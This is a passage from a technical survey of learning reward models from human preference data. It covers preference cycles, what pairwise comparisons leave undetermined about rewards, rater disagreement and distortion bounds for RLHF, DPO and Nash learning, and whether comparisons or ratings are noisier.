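Some researchers treat cycles as mistakes to remove. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found cycles in 5.0% of four-response sets judged by GPT-5.2 and 8.2% of those judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. Random verdicts would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets. The paper's method finds an order that agrees with most of the judge's verdicts, discards the verdicts that contradict it, and rewards each response by its remaining wins minus losses. A model trained this way scored 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and one trained with Elo scores scored 52.0, each with an error margin of 1.1. *ELSPR* (2025) also removes intransitive judgements from the data used to train LLM judges.

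The low cycle rates fit this view, but the benchmark result adds little support. The gain is within the error margins, and even a larger gain might only show that consistent rewards are easier to train on. The claim that cycles are mostly random errors comes from a noise model that assumes a true ranking exists, which is safest to assume when judges apply one fixed criterion. For this reason, *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using cycles to measure an annotator's inconsistency only on questions with a fixed criterion, such as which sentence is more grammatical.

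Judges who change criteria can produce cycles without making random errors. For example, one response might beat a second on honesty, the second might beat a third on helpfulness, and the third might beat the first on honesty. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built its cyclic test data this way, using separate ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Success on these data shows that a model can represent cycles, but doesn't show that people's choices contain them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports that adding a cyclic part to a small reward model improved its result on an ordinary benchmark by only 1.23%.

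Xing describes another kind of error, which more votes would not remove. Raters may notice some differences more easily than others, so the log-odds reflect attention as well as quality. Suppose a is better than b, and b is better than c, but raters easily notice only the difference between b and c. They might prefer a to b 62% of the time, a to c 62% and b to c 95%. The majority is right about every pair, but Bradley–Terry ranks b first because it wins more votes overall. Limited attention doesn't readily explain the Arena results, however. Bakshi and colleagues point out that it should make votes between near-copies less decisive, but they found that those votes were more decisive.

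To decide between these explanations, a study would need several responses to the same prompt, many votes on every pair, and raters who repeat their judgements after a delay, seeing each pair in both orders.

| Source of cycles | One rater's repeated judgements | Rates across many raters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors around one score | Cycles come and go | Strongly transitive |
| Consistent raters who disagree | The same ranking each time | May form a cycle, adding up to at most 200% |
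| Changing criteria or uneven attention | The same cycle can return | May form a cycle, even above 200% |

None of the studies above has human data of this kind. Collecting it would be expensive, since 100 votes on every pair among five responses means 1,000 votes for one prompt. Even then, votes alone could not show whether a recurring cycle is an error or a considered preference. To find out, researchers would also have to point out differences the raters might have missed and ask them to judge again.

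## What comparisons leave undetermined about the reward

Even if one score per response explains raters' preferences and a developer can collect unlimited votes, many different reward functions will fit those votes equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether this matters. A kind of data is sufficient for a task if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that task. The table applies this test to four changes to a reward function that don't affect how well it fits the votes.

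| Hidden change | Uses it can harm | Uses it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| A constant added to every reward on one prompt | Cut-offs, filtering across prompts | Best-of-N, the best KL-regularised policy |
| Rewards and noise multiplied by the same number | Adding scores from several reward models | Best-of-N |
| A stretched or squeezed scale, if the noise model is wrong | Policy training, trade-offs, gambles | Best-of-N |
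| A constant added to responses never compared with the rest | Nearly everything, including best-of-N | Choices within the group |

### A constant for every prompt

A constant c(x) added to every reward on prompt x cancels from r(x, y) − r(x, y′), and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two responses to one prompt scores of 2 and 1, and two responses to another prompt scores of −5 and −6. It predicts that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time on both prompts. The constant also has no effect on the KL-regularised policy, which produces the higher-scoring response 73% of the time on both prompts if it starts from equal probabilities and τ is 1. But a developer who keeps only responses that score above 0 will keep both responses to the first prompt and neither response to the second.

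DPO has the same limitation. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that even an ideal DPO policy's implicit reward matches the true reward only up to a constant that can differ between prompts. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 on both prompts, so they don't reflect the difference of 7 between the prompts.

Comparing two language models by their average reward is safe only if both averages use the same prompts, because then each prompt's constant enters both averages and cancels out.

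*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether cut-offs transfer between datasets, using six reward models and HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness. A cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% in the other half. For five of the six models, it kept 46–60% of the responses in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Some of that rise may be due to better responses in HelpSteer2, but the scores alone can't show how much.

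### Training algorithms that depend on the constant

The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it can affect the updates made during training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the default algorithm for RLHF, trains an extra network to estimate V(x), the current policy's average reward on prompt x. It then raises or lowers the probability of each sampled response according to its advantage, r(x, y) − V(x). *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proved that PPO is not invariant to the constant, so two reward functions that encode the same preferences can produce different updates from the same starting point.

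If the policy produces the two responses equally often, the correct values of V in the example are 1.5 and −5.5, and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 on both prompts. But if V starts at 0, the advantages are 2 and 1 on the first prompt and −5 and −6 on the second. Early updates therefore push the probabilities of both responses up on the first prompt and down on the second. These pushes would cancel over many samples, because the probabilities must sum to one, but in a small batch they add noise.

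Wu and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards, so any constant added to both rewards cancels out. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57% of the time. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the constant, because P3O also updates whole responses rather than single tokens.

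Later algorithms often remove the constant by normalising rewards within each prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Both prompts in the example then give advantages of +1 and −1. A prompt whose responses scored 2 and 1.9 would give the same advantages, because the division also discards the size of the gap. Wu and colleagues mention a simpler practice, which is to centre the rewards so that their overall average is zero. This fixes one constant for the whole dataset but leaves the differences between prompts in place.

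### The unit of reward

Let s be the amount of noise in raters' judgements, so that the probability of preferring y to y′ is σ((r(y) − r(y′))/s). Multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number k changes nothing:

(k·r(y) − k·r(y′)) / (k·s) = (r(y) − r(y′)) / s.

Bradley–Terry sets s to 1, so it measures rewards in units of rater noise. With a single reward model this does little harm, because tuning τ can compensate for it.

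The unit matters when a developer adds scores from several reward models. Suppose 73% of raters find answer A more helpful than answer B, while 88% find B safer. A leads by 1 on helpfulness and B by 2 on safety, so B has the higher total. If the helpfulness raters had been more careful, with a third of the noise, 95% of them would have preferred A. A would then have led by 3 on helpfulness and had the higher total, even though the answers were the same.

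The noise may also differ between responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, with

p(y ≻ y′) = Φ( (r(y) − r(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²) ).

Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. A 73% majority may therefore reflect a small difference that raters judge precisely or a large one that they judge imprecisely. This is another reason vote shares could not settle the trade-off between the child's dose and the thank-you note.

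Errors can also be correlated, and *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal the correlations in a model with normally distributed noise. Suppose a commuter chooses between a car, a red bus and a blue bus, and every pair splits evenly. If the errors are independent, the car wins a third of the three-way choices. If the two buses share nearly all their errors, it wins about half. The pairwise votes are identical in both cases, so predicting which of three drafts users will pick requires observing some three-way choices.

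### The shape of the scale

Bradley–Terry's logistic curve determines how vote shares translate into reward gaps. If a 73% majority corresponds to a gap of 1, the logistic curve assigns a gap of 6.9 to a 99.9% majority, while Thurstone's normal curve assigns about 5.0. Both curves rank the responses in the same order, but training a policy on the two sets of rewards would give different results.

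Many comparisons among several responses to one prompt can help to identify the curve that relates reward gaps to choice probabilities, because the reward gap from a to c must equal the gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c. A dataset with one pair per prompt doesn't allow this check. Only raters' disagreements give information about the size of a gap, so a wrong assumption about the noise in their votes distorts the estimated sizes.

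If the noise can differ from pair to pair, even the order may be lost. In Xing's model of limited attention, the log-odds of preferring i to j are

β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η,

where v is the reward, β is the attention that raters pay to the difference, and η is a default leaning that has nothing to do with quality. Both β and η can vary between pairs. For any rewards whatsoever, some set of defaults reproduces every vote share exactly. A 73% majority for a over b has log-odds of 1. A reward gap of 1 in favour of a explains it, but so does a gap of 1 in favour of b together with a default leaning of 2 towards a. If all defaults are zero, the votes show which response is better but not by how much.

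Collecting more votes or using a larger network would not remove this ambiguity, and pooling different types of raters without labelling them can create a similar one. The developer has to make an assumption about attention or measure it separately.

### Responses that nobody compared

Comparisons can also leave a constant undetermined within a single prompt. Suppose raters compare two answers with each other and two refusals with each other, but never an answer with a refusal. The answers get scores of 2 and 1, and the refusals get 1 and 0. Adding 5 to both refusals' scores fits the votes equally well, but best-of-N sampling would then return a refusal instead of an answer. In their survey of the Bradley–Terry model, Fang and colleagues explain that, in general, ranking all the items requires a chain of comparisons between every pair of them.

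A neural reward model will still score the answers against the refusals, because it computes both scores from shared features. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that such scores are meaningful only if similar training comparisons connect the two responses. Raters may have compared answers with refusals on related prompts, and the network can generalise from those votes. If they never compared the two on any prompt, how the two groups' scores compare depends on the network and its training procedure rather than on anyone's preferences.

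### Tasks with many steps

In robotics and games, raters usually compare short clips of behaviour, and the model adds up the rewards of the steps in each clip. Adding a constant b to every step of two k-step clips changes both totals by k·b, so the difference between them stays the same. Whole episodes can differ in length, in which case the constant changes their totals by different amounts.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and reaching a goal five steps away adds 10. Going straight there yields 10 − 5 = 5, and wandering only lowers the total. Adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but each step now yields 1. Going straight to the goal yields 15, and an agent that wanders forever passes that total after 15 steps. Subtracting a constant can instead penalize extra steps so heavily that the agent ends the episode as soon as possible, even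 by crashing.

In tasks without randomness or discounting of later rewards, an agent will avoid finishing if it can follow any loop with a positive total reward, and it will finish if every loop has a negative total (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*). Many researchers avoid this issue by giving every episode the same length.

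Knox and colleagues instead add clips that continue after the episode has ended, with a reward of zero for each extra step. A three-step clip whose episode ends after one step contains the constant once, while an ordinary three-step clip contains it three times, so the constant no longer cancels when the two are compared. In their simulations, this moved the learned values towards the right level, but not all the way.

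### Sums of reward or regret

Adding up a clip's rewards may also be the wrong account of how people judge it. Suppose each step costs 1, and one clip shows two steps towards the goal while another shows two steps away from it. Both total −2, so the model predicts an even split, although most people would presumably prefer the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. In a task without randomness,

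regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V* is the most reward that an agent can still earn from a given state. The clip that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to do so, for example when episodes vary in length. Regret also predicted people's choices better than summed reward in a grid-world delivery game. However, the regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is less likely where they lack expertise.

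The 2024 paper examines what happens when raters judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. Training then estimates how much worse each action is than the best available one. An exact estimate could safely serve as a reward, because the best action in every state would get 0 and all others would get negative values. A real estimate will be somewhat too high or too low, which can bring back the wandering problem. Choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state avoids this and makes the reinforcement-learning stage unnecessary.

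RLHF for chatbots usually trains each reply for its own score and ignores later turns. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward, but correct if raters already took the consequences into account, in which case adding up scores over a conversation would be a mistake. Votes on single replies cannot show which interpretation is right, because both fit the same logistic formula to the same data.

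### Influencing how people compare

One can also try to change how raters answer, rather than changing the model to suit them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rewards in a driving game and then asked them to compare clips. Showing 82 participants either each clip's sum of rewards or its regret made their choices follow that number more closely than the choices of 42 participants who saw neither. This is only a proof of concept, because in practice nobody knows the true reward in advance.

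Training people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten participants per group, also shifted their choices towards that quantity. The effect carried over to a different game for sums but not for regret, which participants found more tiring to apply. The lightest intervention was to change only the question participants were asked. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices towards sums by a small but statistically significant amount, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret.

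People whom the researchers trained to use sums followed the model more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of sums. The groups were small and the tasks were simple games, but the results suggest that the wording of a question can affect the inferred reward even if people's values stay the same.

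### Supplying the missing information

Comparisons across prompts can fix the constants. If raters find the first prompt's response that scored 2 and the second prompt's response that scored −5 equally good, the second prompt's scores need to rise by 7. In principle, one well-measured cross-prompt comparison for each additional prompt is enough. The cross-prompt comparisons of Sun and colleagues could serve this purpose, if people can make them consistently.

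The developer can also choose a reference response for each prompt, give it a reward of 0, and measure the other responses against it. This fixes the constant by definition, but a score of 1 then means "better than the reference", and the reference may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a similar method on HelpSteer. For each prompt, they averaged a reward model's scores on 12 reference responses written by two small language models, then subtracted that average from the reward model's score for each candidate response. They kept the top-scoring 30% of candidates across all prompts. Without the subtraction, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20–3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction lowered the selected responses' average by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six reward models,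 even though it didn't change the ranking of responses to any prompt.

The raw scores must therefore have contained useful information about which prompts had good responses. The three models trained on comparisons lost more on average than the three trained on ratings (0.25 points against 0.11), even though their training loss does not determine the constants. Perhaps the features that distinguish good responses to one prompt also help to identify good responses across prompts. Constants that the comparisons don't determine are not necessarily random in practice, but they are not guaranteed to be right.

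Ratings can fix the constants directly. Let e be the difference between a response's predicted and actual rating, and ē its average over the responses to one prompt. The mean squared error on that prompt splits into two parts:

mean of e² = mean of (e − ē)² + ē².

The first part depends only on differences between responses, and the second fixes the prompt's level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without the second part. Including it raised the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.118 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 0.095 for one with 0.6 billion. But the larger model ordered 75.3% of same-prompt pairs correctly with the second part and 76.1% without it, so a benchmark that tests only such pairs would have given a higher score to the version that was worse at filtering.

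To determine the unit of reward, the developer must already know at least one quantity in that unit. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that known margins can be used for this. If a comparison between a and b depends on (r(a) − r(b) − m)/q, where m is the known margin for that pair and q is the scale, then adding this expression over the comparisons of a with b, b with c, and c with a cancels the rewards. The result is the sum of the margins divided by −q, which determines q unless the margins sum to zero.

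Coarse ratings can fix both the level and the unit of the reward. Fang and colleagues extend their unequal-noise model with two yes-or-no labels, one for whether a response passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. Suppose the low threshold, "acceptable", is at 0 and the high one, "excellent", is at 2. If 84% of raters call a response acceptable and 16% call it excellent, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above its mean, so the mean r is 1 and the standard deviation s is 1. If the shares for another response are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2, which means raters disagree more about it.

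In one experiment, adding these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels. In other runs, using half of the labels kept most of the gain. But the labels came from an existing reward model or from LLM judges rather than from people, so some of the gain may reflect those models' existing ability to judge answers. With human labels, the method would also depend on raters agreeing about what counts as acceptable and excellent.

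## What happens when raters disagree

Most preference datasets mix votes from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who cast each vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the model, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' votes makes the assistant mention the grants less. This benefits the majority very little and deprives low-income students of information they need to afford college.

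### What a pooled score measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled votes ranks each response by its expected win rate, the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. They assume unlimited votes, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that also covers unequal sampling. The proof uses the same condition as Munos and colleagues, that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. It doesn't assume that a true score exists, so the result holds however much raters disagree.

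Suppose 50% of people rank three responses A-B-C, 5% rank them A-C-B, and 45% rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. B therefore has the highest average win rate (70%, against 55% for A and 25% for C), so pooled training ranks it first. B is the compromise, since 95% of people put it first or second, while 45% put A last. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that this rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

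If A's supporters care much more than everyone else, A both beats every rival by majority vote and has the highest average utility, meaning the average benefit to people, but pooled training still ranks B higher. Many developers replace split votes with the majority verdict before training, which would put A first in this example. This changes the voting rule to one that counts how many rivals a response beats, so it does more than remove noise.

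Pooled scores rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This assumption fails for low-income students, who share a reason to want the same information, though it might hold for random quirks of taste.

### How errors reveal strength of preference

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B to A by 10. B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, but if nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The votes would be the same if B's supporters preferred it by only 1 unit, but then A's average utility would be higher by 0.2. No algorithm can use error-free votes to tell these two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that such votes cannot always determine which response has the higher average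 utility.

Now suppose each person votes according to the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness β, so that someone who prefers A by d units votes for A with probability σ(βd). A higher β means fewer errors.

| Sharpness β | A's supporters who vote for A | B's supporters who vote for B | A's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 42% |
| 1 | 73% | Nearly 100% | 44% |
| 5 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 60% |
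| No errors | 100% | 100% | 60% |

At β = 1, B wins, as it should. A's supporters have such a weak preference that about a quarter of them vote for B by mistake, while B's supporters almost never err. At β = 5, both groups vote reliably, and A wins because it has more supporters. The winner changes at β ≈ 1.6, where one in six of A's supporters votes for B. Strength of preference affects comparison data through raters' errors, so more careful raters can make the pooled ranking worse.

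When β is very small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line over the relevant range, and A's share of the votes is close to

1/2 + β · (average utility of A − average utility of B)/4.

The response with the higher average utility then gets slightly more votes. At β = 0.01, A gets 49.15% of the votes, and it would take about 14,000 votes for its shortfall from 50% to reach two standard errors.

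Errors give only limited information about how strong a strong preference is. At β = 1, B's supporters already vote almost unanimously when the gap is 10, so a gap of 100 would hardly change the votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people prefer one response by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The offensive response wins 56% of the votes at β = 1, although its average utility is 0.6 lower than the alternative's.

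The method also requires everyone to be equally error-prone. Suppose B's supporters prefer it by only 1 unit but are ten times as careful as A's supporters (β = 10 rather than β = 1). A again gets 44% of the votes, but now A has the higher average utility.

Comparisons with other responses can also give some information about how strong a preference is. Suppose there are eight more responses, and B's supporters rank all of them between B and A, while A's supporters rank A just above B. A still wins 60% of its direct comparisons with B, but with error-free votes and equal sampling, B's average win rate is 33 percentage points higher than A's. The size of this effect depends on how many responses lie between the two. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and each paraphrase counts as another response.

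### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and everyone votes by Bradley–Terry with the same β. The distortion of a method is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

(highest average utility of any allowed policy) / (average utility of the policy the method produces),

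given unlimited votes. A distortion of 2 means that people may get half the average utility they could have had. The allowed policies are either all policies or those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. Because utilities here lie between 0 and 1, β = 1 in the 60/40 example corresponds to β = 10 in this setting.

If each person casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

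(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The bound is often written as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) shrinks to zero as β grows. If people choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of votes, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

Suppose 2.3% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority nearly always votes for the special response, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than for it. These effects cancel, so every pair splits 50–50. The votes therefore don't reveal which response is special, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

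Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no allowed rival beats more than half the time, achieves this bound. Write U for average utility. The logistic curve bends, but straight lines above and below it give

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ β · [L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π′)],

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The left side cannot be negative, because π′ doesn't beat π more than half the time. So U(π′)/U(π) is at most L/ℓ, which equals the bound above.

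RLHF and DPO have the same optimum in this analysis, and their guarantees are worse.

| Method | Distortion with no KL constraint | Distortion with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | (1/2 + o(1))β | (1/2 + o(1))β |
| RLHF and DPO | At least (1 − o(1))β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit under some ways of choosing pairs |

These are worst cases, and Nash learning's guarantee also weakens as raters become more reliable. With error-free votes in the 60/40 example, Nash learning chooses A, just as RLHF does, even though B's average utility is 6.7 times A's if we set the utility of each person's less-preferred response to zero.

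### Why the choice of pairs matters

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses the policy can produce. The following example is a version of Gölz and colleagues' construction, with β = 4.6.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 95% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
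| Share of votes against c | 4.8% | 5.9% | – |

Suppose 68% of raters would pick response a over response b, but a third response, c, appears in the data 100 times as often as either. Nearly all comparisons involving a or b are then against c, and b does slightly better in these because a few raters strongly prefer it. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win, b's expected win rate is 6.6% and a's is 5.9%, so RLHF gives b the higher reward. If all three responses appeared equally often, a's expected win rate would be 41% and b's would be 29%.

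Without a KL constraint, this error would be harmless because the policy would choose c. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, the constraint can force the policy to choose mainly between a and b. RLHF then picks b, which has about a quarter of a's average utility, while Nash learning picks a because it uses the direct comparison between a and b.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any fixed β when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. This matters for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. In ordinary RLHF, developers often collect comparisons of responses from the reference policy itself, which removes the mismatch in the example. Nobody has established how large the distortion can be in that case.

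### Telling raters apart

A developer who knew which group of raters cast each vote could fit a separate score for each group. Whether anonymous votes reveal the groups depends on the question raters answer. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives the example of two equally large groups with exactly opposite tastes. The votes on every pair split 50–50, whether the groups' preferences are strong or weak.

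Choices among three responses can distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are indifferent. Suppose a formal, a neutral and a casual answer have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half the raters, and −2, 0 and 2 for the rest. Raters asked to pick their favourite would choose the neutral answer 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, with unlimited people, one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that a person's tastes don't affect which responses they see.

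Pairwise votes can sometimes reveal how raters differ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if there are exactly two types of rater, each following Bradley–Terry, the exact preference rates for five or more items almost always determine both types. Equal-sized groups with opposite tastes are among the exceptions. This is compatible with the earlier result because it fixes the number of types in advance. If the number is unknown, it is always possible that some raters have opposite tastes and that their combined votes look the same as those of indifferent raters.

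Recovering the types from limited data is harder. In simulations by Chawla and colleagues, the method usually worked but failed when many types had similar scores or when noise dominated. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. Models trained on three-way choices predicted the preferences of each opposite type with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. When the true types were known during training, accuracy reached 76% and 77%, so adding a third option recovered only part of the missing information.

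Recording who cast each vote also helps, because many varied comparisons from one person can reveal that person's tastes, though the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward. A simpler question is whether a 50–50 split means that two groups firmly disagree or that everyone is indifferent and guesses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous binary votes cannot separate lasting disagreement from forced choices, however good the estimator. Asking the same people again can tell them apart, because people with firm views will repeat their answers, while people who guess afresh will match their earlier answer only half the time.

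Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response, to show where hidden context matters. One version of their model outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each rater used. In the first version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the pooled data.

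They then used prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of the second version's score distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method can therefore flag contested responses, but it doesn't recover which raters hold which preferences. It treats the scores of two responses as independent, although the same person's values may raise one and lower the other.

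If the developer knows which groups users belong to, the policy can give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one error-free comparison per person for training and measured average utility on the ratings of held-out people. For each of six overlapping groups, they compared the policy with the best single mix of coffees for that group.

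| Policy | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Uses group membership | 1.08 |
| Serves the four coffees equally often, without training | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Training one policy on everyone's votes left the worst-served group further from its best mix than no training did. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so other groupings might show smaller gains. They also treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, which assumes that the same rating means the same thing for everyone.

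### Whether ratings escape the problem

In theory, regression on ratings has a clear advantage because the model learns the mean rating. If people report their utilities accurately on a shared scale, the model recovers average utility, even without information about who gave each rating. In the 60/40 example, it would put B ahead by 3.4. It would also put the Pell Grant information first if the benefit to low-income students outweighs the small inconvenience to everyone else.

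But people may not use the rating scale in the same way. Suppose everyone gives their preferred response 5 out of 5 and the other 1. A then averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and B averages 2.6. The majority's choice again scores higher, and the ratings contain no more information about strength of preference than error-free comparisons do.

Less extreme differences can be described by a stretch a and a shift b for each rater, as in Raj's model, so that a person with utility u(y) gives the rating a · u(y) + b. If raters receive responses at random, the average rating of y approaches

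E[a · u(y)] + E[b].

The second term is the same for every response, so differences in shift cancel out with enough ratings. Differences in stretch do not, because they give some people's preferences more weight than others'. Zhang and colleagues describe two users with the same tastes. One rates three films 1, 4 and 7, and the other rates them 7, 8 and 9. If the second user had the opposite tastes and rated them 9, 8 and 7, the averages would be 5, 6 and 7, which follows the first user's order. That result is right if the first user cares more about the films, but arbitrary if they just use more of the scale.

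Rescaling every rater's scores to the same spread would give both users equal weight, but in the 60/40 example it would make a preference of 10 count the same as a preference of 1. The reference questions that Benjamin and colleagues used can show how people use numbers, but not whether a better answer matters more to one person than to another. Willingness to pay doesn't reliably measure this either, since a low-income student may need the grant information most and be able to pay the least for it.

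Averaging ratings also rewards exaggeration. A rater who wants A to win can give it 5 and everything else 1, whatever they really think. Raters can manipulate pooled comparisons too. Someone who wants A to beat B can vote for C over B, even if they prefer B, because each loss lowers B's win rate. Even when ratings are honest and comparable, someone still has to decide whose preferences should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, although in their example, ignoring strength of preference hurts low-income students.

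## Which judgements are noisier, comparisons or ratings?

Honest raters may make more mistakes in one format than in the other. One argument suggests that comparisons can be at best as good as ratings. Ratings of two responses show which is higher, but the two ratings can't be recovered from a single comparison. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about the thing measured.

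*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) explains that the argument is flawed because the inequality applies only to comparisons computed from ratings. A person who sees two items side by side may choose between them without scoring either one, and may make fewer mistakes that way. The argument works only if both formats are equally noisy, which has to be measured.

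### How much information a verdict keeps

Suppose one response is better than another by t, and raters perceive this gap with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. If n raters could report the gap they perceive, the average of their reports would have a variance of 1/n. In a comparison, they report only which response seems better. The better response wins with probability Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, so its share of the votes has a variance of Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))/n. Dividing an error in that share by the slope of the curve, φ(t), turns it into an error in the gap. The variance of the estimated gap is therefore about Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))/(n · φ(t)²), and a comparison keeps the fraction

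φ(t)² / [Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))]

of the information in the perceived gap. For equally good responses this is (1/2π)/(1/4) = 2/π, or about 64%, so 100 comparisons are worth 64 reports of the gap.

| True gap, in standard deviations | Votes for the better response | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Comparisons can make up for this loss only if people make them more accurately or faster than ratings. For equally good responses, the error in a comparison has to be only 20% smaller than the error in the difference between two ratings.

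Near-unanimous votes reveal little about the size of a gap, even when the comparisons are very accurate. The formula implies that once the true gap exceeds about 0.8 standard deviations of the error in the rating difference, one comparison is less informative about the gap's size than two ratings, however accurate the comparison is. Greater accuracy does make the order more certain. The calculation overstates how informative ratings are, because it treats them as exact readings of what the rater perceives, while real raters have to round to a few levels.

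### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

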